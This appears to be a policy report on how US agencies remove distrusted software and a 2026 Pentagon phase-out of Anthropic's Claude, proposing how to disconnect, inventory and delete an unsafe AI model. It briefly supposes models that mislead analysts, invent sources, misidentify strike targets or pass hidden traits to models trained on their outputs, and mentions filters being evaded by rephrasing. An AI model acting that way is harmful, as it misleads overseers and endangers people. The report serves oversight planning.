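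Two months later, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15% of those had found Kaspersky software. Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017) explains that most of these agencies had not chosen it, because it came preinstalled on computers they had bought in bulk. The six agencies that missed the deadline were very small, some with only six to ten people, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing record, *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018).

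Purchasing records can miss software that is already installed. NASA had no record of buying Kaspersky products, yet it had found them on a small number of machines since 2013. Its chief information officer testified that, before the agency had new monitoring tools, it had only a fragmented view of its more than 160,000 components.

The directive didn't cover national security systems, but the military's network defence headquarters had issued its own order on 3 August, nearly six weeks earlier. Essye Miller, a Pentagon cybersecurity official, testified that a search had found none of the listed products. The Pentagon had already decided, based on intelligence, not to use Kaspersky, and Miller did not know whether it had told other agencies. A separate military order can evidently be faster than the civilian one. If an AI model is faulty, the danger is that whichever side learns of the problem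 first may act on its own systems without warning the other.

Homeland Security said that by 9 April 2018 every civilian agency had either confirmed that it had no Kaspersky software or acted to remove it. That was 208 days after the directive, which covered only products sold under the Kaspersky name. Congress had meanwhile passed a broader ban, which took effect on 1 October 2018 and applied to the Pentagon too. It covered any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part".

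That wording made removal far harder. Other companies had built Kaspersky's code into routers and firewalls, and Congress had provided no money to replace them, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks*. One official predicted that the work would take "way longer than a year". The Washington Times (2018) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators many outside suppliers hadn't known their own products contained Kaspersky software.

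*Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* (Brewster, 2019) reported that a security company called Expanse was still detecting traffic to Kaspersky's servers ten months after the deadline. The traffic came from two military networks, eight other government networks and 14 defence contractors. The government insisted that it had fixed the problem. Employees may have installed some of the software, but Expanse thought that much of it was inside other companies' products. This check would not work for a model on an air-gapped network, because a forgotten copy would send no traffic outside it.

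### Huawei, ZTE and TikTok

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 has barred agencies from buying Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment, mainly from Huawei and ZTE, since August 2019. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with a company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. Agency heads could waive the rule for up to two years if they gave Congress a plan for phasing out the equipment, and the Director of National Intelligence could also grant waivers.

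Section 889 restricts purchases and contracts but doesn't order agencies to remove equipment they already own. In July 2019, a month before the first deadline, the security company Forescout found that government networks had 1,162 devices from Hikvision and 822 from Dahua, two Chinese camera makers that the law also names. A Forescout executive told Brewster that customers were still trying to locate the devices, and doubted that anyone could trace every component through several layers of suppliers. A similar law for AI would stop an agency from renewing its licence for a dangerous model but would leave the installed weights running.

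TikTok was much easier to remove. A law of December 2022 required the White House budget office to write standards for removing the Chinese-owned video app, and in February 2023 the office gave agencies 30 days to take it off their devices. A later purchasing rule extended the ban to devices that contractors use for government work, including their employees' own phones. There are exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and security research.

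An administrator who centrally manages an agency's phones can delete TikTok from all of them and block anyone from reinstalling it, and hardly any government work depends on the app. A model hosted in one cloud region is just as easy to switch off centrally, but it is harder to withdraw because people rely on it.

### Acronis and the first exclusion order

The 2018 supply chain security act, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic, also has a procedure for excluding a supplier from many agencies at once. A council of federal agencies recommends the exclusion, and one of three officials can then order it. The Secretary of Homeland Security issues orders for civilian systems, and the Secretary of Defense issues them for the Pentagon and most other national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence issues them for the intelligence agencies and for systems that hold sensitive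 compartmented information, which is intelligence with extra limits on access.

The first public order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) came in September 2025, against the Swiss company Acronis. It bars intelligence agencies from buying or using the company's cybersecurity and data protection products, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). Agencies must also remove existing copies from intelligence systems and systems that hold compartmented information. The General Services Administration then removed Acronis from its own contracts, although the order didn't bind civilian agencies. The order also covers the company's subsidiaries and affiliates, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

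This is the only precedent aimed specifically at classified systems, and it would be a poor model for a safety emergency. The order took effect on 11 July, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), but the Director's office published it about two months later. Contractors need to check the government's list for new orders only every three months (*First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*). A contractor who relied on that list could therefore have learned of the order about five months after it took effect.

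The National Law Review reported that the order also gives no reason for the exclusion. Officials may have had to protect the intelligence behind the decision. But if they withdrew a model for misleading people, analysts would need to know what it got wrong so they could check their earlier reports.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's AI, within days of the release of its R1 model. A statutory ban followed in December, in section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The section required the Secretary of Defense, within 30 days, to order the "exclusion and removal" of DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices, but it set no deadline for completing the removal. Contractors face a firmer rule,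 which has barred them since mid-January 2026 from using DeepSeek's AI to perform a Pentagon contract.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations or "mission critical functions", and must then take steps to reduce the risk. The testing exception makes sense, because evaluators can't study a dangerous model without running it. The exception for critical functions is riskier, because almost any command that depends on a model could claim it.

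Section 1532 also covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, and from companies in which High Flyer owns at least 20%. The Secretary must consider similar guidance for other developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The section makes no exception for classified systems. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a separate provision in the same legislation for intelligence agencies, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* adds that the restrictions extend to those agencies' contractors.

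### SolarWinds and Ivanti: unplug first, rebuild later

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hacked SolarWinds' network management software, which is widely used in the US government, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The hackers hid a backdoor in the company's own updates, so agencies installed it themselves. On Sunday 13 December, CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. Each department's chief information officer had to attest by noon on Monday that the department had done so.

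CISA could move so fast because it asked agencies to do very little on the first day. *ED 21-01* called disconnection "the only known mitigation measure currently available" and barred agencies from reinstalling the software until further notice. Before disconnecting the affected machines, agencies with the right skills had to copy their memory and disks to preserve evidence. Five days later, CISA narrowed the list of affected versions, which meant that some agencies had disconnected software that turned out not to have the backdoor.

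Restoring the software took much longer than disconnecting it. In January 2021, CISA let agencies resume using it if they accepted the remaining risk, installed a version that the NSA had examined, and cut it off from the public internet. Agencies that had run a bad version also had to rebuild the system, change its passwords, and label and isolate old backups so that nobody would restore the backdoor by mistake. Where investigators found signs of a deeper intrusion, the machines stayed disconnected until the agency had consulted CISA. Those agencies had until 16 July 2021 to finish the clean-up or give CISA a plan with a completion date. That was 215 days after the first order, about as long as civilian agencies had taken to deal with Kaspersky, but the dangerous software was off the network for that whole period, whereas Kaspersky's could keep running for at least the first three months.

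CISA also warned that the repaired version might not be safe. The attackers had spent a long time inside SolarWinds' development process and probably knew the code well enough to find other flaws.

On 19 January 2024, CISA told agencies to apply temporary protections to Ivanti's remote-access equipment and to install patches within 48 hours of their release (CISA (2024)). Attackers found ways around the protections, and on 31 January CISA gave agencies until the end of 2 February to disconnect every device. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* required agencies to reset each device to factory settings, rebuild it with upgraded software, and replace its keys and passwords before reconnecting it.

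A filter on a faulty model is a similar temporary protection, and it can fail in the same way if users rephrase a blocked request or the fault turns up in a different task. When officials install the filter, they should decide what evidence would make them switch the model off. Otherwise they will have to argue about it after the filter fails, while the model is still running.

### What an order against a model would have to cover

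The two Kaspersky bans show how much a removal order depends on naming the product correctly. An order to remove "Claude", or an inventory search for that name, might miss a copy inside an integrator's product. An order covering any product that contains the model would include that copy, but it would work only if the integrator knows and reports what it has built in. Software suppliers often didn't know that their products contained Kaspersky software. Integrators should be more aware of a frontier model, because it is expensive to run and hard to include by accident. The greater risk may be a fine-tuned or compressed copy.

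The DeepSeek ban covers future versions by including any "successor artificial intelligence". That wording suits a ban on a distrusted developer, but it would be a serious mistake in an order about a safety fault, because it would also ban the corrected model. A safety order should list the faulty versions, with their hashes, and cover every model anyone has made from those weights. The developer's new versions could then go through the usual tests.

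The order also needs to cover **contractors**, though earlier orders differ in how much contractor activity they include. The first Kaspersky directive included systems that contractors ran for an agency, and the TikTok and DeepSeek bans extend to government work on contractors' own equipment. Section 889 also covers a contractor's unrelated business. For a faulty model, the scope of the TikTok and DeepSeek bans seems best. A contractor's engineers might use the model to write software for a classified system, and its mistakes could then reach the government even though the model never runs on a government network. The Pentagon has little reason to interfere if the contractor's marketing staff use it to draft advertisements.

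A model differs most from the earlier products in its need for a substitute. NASA already used another company's antivirus software, and the Pentagon had licences for two others, so removing Kaspersky mostly meant finding it. An agency that removes its only frontier model has to find another that can do the same work, test it, and rewrite prompts and tools for it. When Congress ordered agencies to replace routers and firewalls, it made even that simpler job harder by not paying for new ones. An order to remove a model should therefore come with money for the replacement and for the computing power to test it.

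### Disconnect now, or phase out by a date?

How quickly agencies had to act seems to have depended on whether officials had evidence of harm already under way. In November 2017, Jeanette Manfra, the Homeland Security official responsible for the Kaspersky directive, told Congress that she had no conclusive evidence that the software had been used to breach agency networks. Agencies had 90 days before they had to start removing it, and Kaspersky had until 10 November to object in writing. The company later sued and lost on appeal (ITPro's *Kaspersky loses Court of Appeals battle to reverse US government ban*). In the SolarWinds and Ivanti cases, attackers were already using the products to break in.

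Phasing out a model lets its users keep working while engineers test a replacement. Cutting it off suddenly could cause harm of its own. A command that relies on the model to sort thousands of intercepted messages overnight might not read an important one until the next afternoon. Staff under pressure might also turn to an unapproved tool. The warning may also be wrong, or may apply only to a task that people can stop giving the model. A phase-out also suits a dispute with a vendor whose product still works, as Claude did.

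The case for disconnecting at once is that a fault keeps doing damage while officials plan. If a model misled each of 50 offices once a week, it could produce about 640 misleading reports before the Kaspersky timetable required anyone to begin removing it, compared with about 14 under the two-day Ivanti deadline. Officials can't take back a decision already made on bad advice, but they can reverse a disconnection within hours if the alarm proves false, since the files are still there.

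Disconnecting first is usually better for a model found unsafe, with written exceptions for particular tasks where stopping would be more dangerous than continuing. Each exception should expire after a few days unless an authorizing official renews it. A phase-out makes more sense if the evidence is weak or people can reliably check everything the model produces.

An order to disconnect would need different wording on an air-gapped network. CISA could tell agencies to unplug a device because the attackers were outside the network. A classified model has no internet connection to cut, and any damage it did would come through the users and tools inside the network. "Disconnect" would have to mean stopping the service, or at least cutting the model off from its tools and from everyone except the investigators.

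The same order should tell staff to keep the weights for now. CISA had agencies copy the SolarWinds machines before shutting them down because investigators needed to learn what the intruders had done. Evaluators will likewise need the faulty model to reproduce the fault and check that the replacement doesn't share it.

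## The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems in 2026

President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 required most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but gave the Pentagon and agencies like it six months to phase them out. Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The Pentagon moved its deadline twice and took about 220 days, partly because the war on Iran began the day after the order.

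| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban; the first civilian agencies cut access |
| 6 March | 7 | A Pentagon memo sets a 180-day deadline |
| 2 April | 34 | A second memo restarts the 180 days |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 8 June | 101 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements |
| 27 August | 181 | Original six-month deadline |
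| 10 September | 195 | An official says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 29 September | 214 | Final deadline |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

### How much depended on Claude

In March, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) makes the stronger claim that it was the only model authorized for classified use until shortly before then. That is hard to reconcile with DISA's approval of Microsoft's OpenAI service for Secret data a year earlier. Other models were probably available, but few military users seem to have built much on them.

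Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had become "deeply embedded" in the department. Anthropic's rivals had been less aggressive about winning large customers by sending engineers to work with them.

The most important dependence on Claude was in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven, which had Claude built into it, was helping the military find and rank targets in Iran in real time. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarizing them and picking out patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told the network that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them.

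In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Maven could therefore run without Claude, but its users would have to do much more of the reading themselves.

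Staff across the Pentagon also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software. According to Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) came from Claude Code.

Michael said he recognized the danger of the Pentagon's dependence on Claude after the January raid that captured Maduro. He imagined Claude failing or refusing a request during the next such operation, and told Hegseth about the risk. He called it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". The Pentagon's reliance on Claude was therefore one of its reasons for removing the model and the main obstacle to removing it quickly.

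### Three deadlines

Hegseth's announcement on 27 February allowed Anthropic to keep providing its services for "no more than six months", or until 27 August. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave components 180 days in a memo. CBS News and Reuters date the memo to 6 March, which would make the deadline 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to 5 March, which would make the deadline 1 September.

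Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed that Davies had signed a second memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon did not explain the change. A week earlier, Judge Lin had blocked the supply chain risk designation but left the Pentagon free to switch vendors lawfully, so Davies may have wanted an order that no longer depended on the designation.

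The first memo told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). That order makes sense if the fear is sabotage. If the problem is a fault that leads to bad summaries, it might be better to start where people check the model's work least. A rushed change to a nuclear system could also do more harm than the fault.

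The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after the second memo. On 9 July, 98 days into the Pentagon's 180-day period, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a notice asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those who first learned of the order from this notice had 54 days to comply.

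The Air Force took seven weeks to issue its one-page memo, which was workable because the deadline for removal was six months. With a 30-day deadline, the order would have come out 19 days after the deadline had passed. An urgent order would have to go directly to the people who run each system, with the services' own paperwork following later.

### The exemption for critical work

Only Davies could let a component keep using Claude after the deadline. She wrote that she would consider an exemption only if the work was critical, directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". The component also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The memo limited exemptions to "rare and extraordinary circumstances", but Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The number of requests Davies received or granted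 isn't publicly known.

This rule is narrower than the one in the DeepSeek ban, which lets the Secretary exempt any "mission critical" function. This rule also requires that no alternative exist. In early March that requirement would have excluded very few classified users, because Claude was the only frontier model most of them had. By September they could use ChatGPT or Grok, and far fewer could have qualified under the same wording.

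Having one person decide also makes it harder for each command to exempt itself. But a chief information officer may know little about a particular intelligence task, and can't review hundreds of requests in a day.

### What contractors had to remove

The ban also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify companies, which then had to certify that they had fully complied by the deadline. Turner said it was very hard for most vendors to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. A vendor might, for example, have used open-source code that Anthropic wrote.

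Breaking Defense noted that even an inventory could be difficult, since a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude. Companies also had to decide what counted as use. The Air Force laboratory wanted them to find Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had taken a narrower position in the California case, saying that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid this by other means.

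A safety order shouldn't copy that distinction, because a faulty model can pass its mistakes on through the code it writes.

### Civilian agencies stopped within days

The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude on the day of the president's order. The California court's account of the following week shows how quickly others followed:

- The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.
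- State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and drop it as a subcontractor.
- The Treasury announced its ban on Monday 2 March, and Claude was gone from its systems by the end of the week.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March.
- Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks to keep all staff from reaching Anthropic's tools.

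The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, told its teams to pause work that used the model and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. National security work doesn't always need a long phase-out, because research can usually wait a few weeks even though an analyst supporting a war often can't.

Some agencies acted before they knew what they would lose without Claude. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The chief information officer of one civilian federal agency, however, told Reuters that the agency planned to "slow-roll" the phase-out, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline.

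The civilian agencies had an easier job because most could close accounts or block a web service on an unclassified network, and their staff could switch to another company's chatbot. They also seem to have measured success differently. The Treasury was finished when its employees could no longer open Claude, but Michael counted work as "transitioned", which implies that another model had taken it over. The Pentagon could have finished much sooner if it had only had to cut off access. The court's account of the civilian shutdowns doesn't cover how much work stopped or how long it took to resume.

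The comparison also covers only a short period. Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped agencies under her jurisdiction from enforcing the president's order, while the Pentagon continued under Davies's second memo.

### Why the Pentagon took so long

Installing another model was apparently easier than replacing what people had built around Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But Reuters reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven's software, and that developers would lose agents they had made to search through vast amounts of data.

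Security reviews added more time. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Another contractor expected it to take months. Kahn called software changes in the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Saunders's estimate proved too long, at least for most of the work. Officials may have treated a new model as a change to an approved system instead of certifying it from scratch, or shortened the reviews because the Secretary wanted results.

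The slow start to the removal is better documented than the reviews. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Nearly three months later, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

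Many users did not want to switch. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career technology staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor considered Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were delaying the switch because they were still using Claude to create workflows after the removal order, which added to the work of removing it.

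This was partly stubbornness, but also a reasonable bet. Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei in early March, and the injunction came three weeks later. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Anyone who thought the ban might soon end had little reason to spend a month rebuilding a workflow. Reuters found contractors and officials debating whether to move fully to another vendor or to remove Claude in a way that would make it easy to bring back.

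Marine Colonel Arlon Smith said as early as 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, citing the department's guidance (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). He didn't say how much the Marines had been using it, so they may have had little to replace.

The war made the ban harder to carry out because every interruption did more harm. It also helped the Pentagon keep the ban in force. When the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the designation, its judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

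Removing a model over a safety fault would involve some of the same delays, because Palantir would still have to rebuild workflows and the replacement would still need testing. Users would probably resist less, since they wouldn't expect a settlement with the vendor to fix the problem. But if the fault were rare, most of them would never have seen it and would know only that officials wanted to take away a tool that had always worked for them. Showing them examples of the fault would probably do more to change their minds than another memo.

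The 220 days are also a poor estimate of how fast the Pentagon could have moved. Its components knew they had until late September, and Michael reported that about 10% of the work remained less than three weeks before the deadline. The same staff might have finished in half the time under a shorter deadline, or they might have sent Davies many more exemption requests.

### The replacements, and the claim that all went smoothly

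OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on 28 February, and Michael soon tried to bring in xAI and Google. He needed redundancy and said, "I want all of them." By October, the Pentagon was using models from all three companies, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said people building AI applications could choose which model to use.

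Michael told reporters in September that the transition had "been great". According to Vincent, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Sankar told CBS on 11 October that the change had not affected operations.

Both men had an interest in saying so. Michael had written the memorandum that justified the ban, and Sankar said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither gave figures on errors, missed intelligence or analysts' time. Michael may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with a version of Claude that was several months old. That would be a fair comparison of what users had available, but not of the two companies' best models.

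Even so, the claims may be largely true of the final months. The complaints that Reuters collected date from the first three weeks, before most replacements had arrived. One official said staff were then using Excel for some of the data searches that Claude had done for them. This made staff less productive, but Sankar could reasonably say it had no effect on combat operations if Maven kept working.

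Another official told DefenseScoop in September that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, which didn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email. A better model wouldn't have removed those limits, so the complaint is weaker evidence against the replacements than it seems.

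Switching models could also cause errors that are harder to notice than an outage. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much), worried that this bias would increase slightly during the transition. Users might keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the heaviest users to be the most exposed because they had built the most customized workflows. An analyst could easily miss one of the new model's mistakes and regard the transition as a success.

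### When did Claude leave Maven?

Michael said on 10 September that all the work in Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use there in late September. These accounts can't both be right if they refer to the whole system.

Michael spoke on the record and had access to the figures, while the BBC's sources were anonymous. But he had a strong interest in showing that the Pentagon no longer needed Anthropic, whose lawsuit was then before the D.C. Circuit. His timeline is also tight. If the Pentagon was still testing replacements on 8 June, Maven would have had to switch soon afterwards for the move to be "months" old by 10 September.

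One possible explanation is that Palantir had made other models the default while some users could still select Claude. Another is that most commands had switched but a few had not. Some older workflows might have kept sending requests to Claude without their users noticing. In any of these cases, a manager could honestly report that the work had moved while someone else still saw Claude answering questions. Sankar's statement in October that Claude had "already been replaced" doesn't settle the matter, because he gave no date.

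The end date for the Pentagon as a whole is also uncertain. The department told the BBC around 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems and puts it at about two months, but the delay from 27 August to 5 October was 39 days. Since 5 October is when the news came out, the last use may have been earlier, and the Pentagon may have met its 29 September deadline without announcing it.

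Michael's 90% figure has a similar problem, because he didn't say what he was counting. Suppose 100 classified applications used Claude and 90 had switched. If the remaining 10 were the busiest, they might have accounted for half of all requests.

None of these statements concerns whether the files were still on a server somewhere. Stopping use and deleting the model are separate jobs.

### Claude Mythos at the NSA

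Part of the Pentagon was reportedly installing a newer Anthropic model while the rest was removing Claude. On 7 April, five days after Davies's second memo, Anthropic announced that it would provide Claude Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. The California court cited news reports from around mid-April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. NASA had ended at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

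The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and Davies had ordered Anthropic's products off all the department's systems. It isn't clear whether the agency had an exemption, or whether it ran Mythos on a classified network. Michael's 90% figure referred to classified work, so it may not have included Mythos. The October statement that use had ended might not have covered the NSA's work either.

There is a good argument for using Mythos. A model that is unusually good at finding security flaws could help protect the networks Davies was worried about, and the NSA is better equipped than most agencies to contain it. Refusing it because of a contract dispute would have left flaws for someone else to find. But its reported use undermines the idea that Anthropic's products were too dangerous to keep, and Judge Lin treated it as evidence against that idea.

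Unpublished exceptions to the ban would also complicate the response to a real fault. If officials believed that the Pentagon had removed all of Anthropic's products, they might not think to warn the NSA about a problem that Mythos shared with earlier models. The people who issue safety warnings need access to a list of any such exceptions.

### What if the order had been to stop within a day?

On 28 February, the Pentagon could probably have switched off most of its access to Claude within 24 hours. Cloud providers could have stopped the service, and Palantir could have disabled it in Maven. Copies inside less obvious products would have taken longer to find. It is harder to say what the military would have done the next morning, at the start of a war and with no other frontier model ready.

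Stanley estimated on day 18 that it would take more than another month to begin moving the users in Iran, so a sudden shutdown might have left them without a replacement for at least seven weeks. Everyone would have had a stronger reason to hurry, and officials could have skipped some of the usual reviews, but they could hardly have connected, tested and approved a new model over a weekend.

If Maven had lost only Claude, it would have kept its maps, databases and other software, so the military would not have gone back to planning on paper. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, whereas with AI one person can do it in four hours. That comparison covers the whole effect of AI on the process, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing Claude alone.

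As a hypothetical example, if Claude saved an analyst 20 minutes of reading on each of 1,000 potential targets a day, losing it would have added about 333 hours of work daily. The military would have needed about 42 more analysts working eight-hour shifts, all with clearances and training in Maven. It might have found them by reassigning people from other work, but that would have taken more than a day.

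Commanders would then have had to choose between striking fewer targets and checking each one less carefully. Striking fewer would have been safer for civilians, but it might have left Iranian missiles in place to hit American forces. If commanders had kept up the pace with less analysis, an order meant to make the system safer could have led to more mistakes. Michael had feared a similar situation, in which the software suddenly goes down and leaves people at risk, but in this case the Pentagon would have caused it.

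A one-day deadline would have made no sense for a contract dispute, but it would be much more reasonable if evaluators had found that the model was confusing hospitals with military buildings. Each extra day of use could then kill people, and preventing those deaths would justify slowing the campaign.

Davies's exemption rule would have worked badly in that case because, with only one model available, almost every important user, including the people choosing targets, could have shown that "no viable alternative" existed. Exemptions from a safety order should depend on whether people can reliably catch the fault in a given task. An analyst might keep using the model to find relevant reports, as long as they read the reports themselves, but the model would stop ranking targets on the first day. That would preserve some of the time saved and remove the most dangerous use.

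The Pentagon is now better able to give such an order. It has several vendors, and Sankar said in late October that Palantir had since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). The simplest test of whether commands can switch in practice would be a drill in which each one turns off its main model for a day and tries to do its normal work with another.

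## Finding every copy, deleting it and proving it is gone

The Pentagon said in October 2026 that it had stopped using Claude, but it did not say whether anyone had deleted the weights. Sources disagreed even about when Maven stopped using Claude, and a model in use is much easier to detect than an idle file on a disk.

To remove a model completely, staff list every place it runs, cut off access, delete the weights, deal with the backups and collect proof. If the model is unsafe, they should cut off access to each copy as they find it rather than wait for a complete list. Before they delete anything, they need to ask lawyers and records officers what they have to keep.

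### What "removed" can mean

An endpoint is the network address where programs send requests to a model. Turning off an endpoint stops the model from answering requests sent there but leaves the model's files in place. When officials say a model is gone, some may mean that its endpoint is off and others that its files have been deleted.

| End state | What has changed | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
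| Users blocked | People can't open the model | A running service that other programs can still call |
| Endpoint off | No program can get an answer | Weights on a disk, ready to restart |
| Weights deleted | Nobody can restart the model | Code, agents and reports that people made with it |
| Everything derived from it replaced | Staff have rebuilt or rechecked that work | Whatever the inventory missed |

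President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and an agency could comply by blocking its users' access. Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, went further and ordered the technology removed from all systems and networks. Read literally, this meant deleting the weights, because a model that is switched off but still on a disk is still on the system. CBS News reported that contractors had to stop using the products on Pentagon work, which would not by itself require them to delete any files.

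The 90% figure that Vincent reported in September is the share of classified work that had moved to other models. Work can move without the old weights being deleted, so officials seem to have measured something weaker than deletion. It is also unclear whether a cloud provider had to delete a copy that it kept for customers outside the Pentagon.

If a model has a safety fault, turning off its endpoint prevents most of the harm on the first day. Deleting the weights mainly prevents someone from restarting the model later by mistake. Replacing everything derived from the model is slow and expensive, and makes sense only where the fault could have spread. If a model invented sources, analysts should recheck its reports, but they don't need to rewrite a program it helped debug.

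### What the inventory has to include

Taft advised contractors to list tools built on Claude as well as Claude itself. A full list for any model would cover:

- endpoints, including those for testing and for emergencies;
- copies of the weights that contractors hold;
- fine-tuned and compressed versions, and add-on files;
- stored snapshots, such as saved images of a server or versions saved partway through fine-tuning;
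- products that call the model indirectly;
- code, agents and smaller models that people built with it.

Staff can find exact copies by searching for files whose hashes match the developer's. This misses copies that someone has fine-tuned or compressed, because their hashes differ. Searching for very large files, or for folders full of medium-sized ones, will find many of these, since frontier models take up so much storage. If the files use the safetensors format, a scan can also compare their headers with the original's, because fine-tuning usually doesn't change the names and sizes of the blocks of weights listed there.

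Indirect use is harder to find. A product might send its requests to an address called "default-model", and the word "Claude" might appear nowhere in its code. The endpoint's logs are more useful than a code search here because they show which accounts sent requests. Staff should check at least a year of logs if they go back that far, since a program that runs once a quarter may not appear in last month's records. Staff will discover some users only when the endpoint is turned off and those users' software stops working.

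Version histories can reveal some of the code a model wrote. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author when it saves changes, but developers can turn this off, and code that someone pasted in by hand carries no label. An agency that has used a faulty model's answers to train another model, such as a smaller one, should test that model for the same fault. In 2025, researchers led by Alex Cloud found that a model trained on another model's answers could pick up its traits, even when the answers seemed unrelated to those traits, when both models came from the same base.

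### Do any rules require such a list?

No current public rule clearly requires an AI inventory for classified networks. Civilian agencies must list their AI uses every year under Memorandum M-25-21, which excludes national security systems. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework required an annual inventory of high-impact AI on those systems, but President Trump rescinded that framework in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

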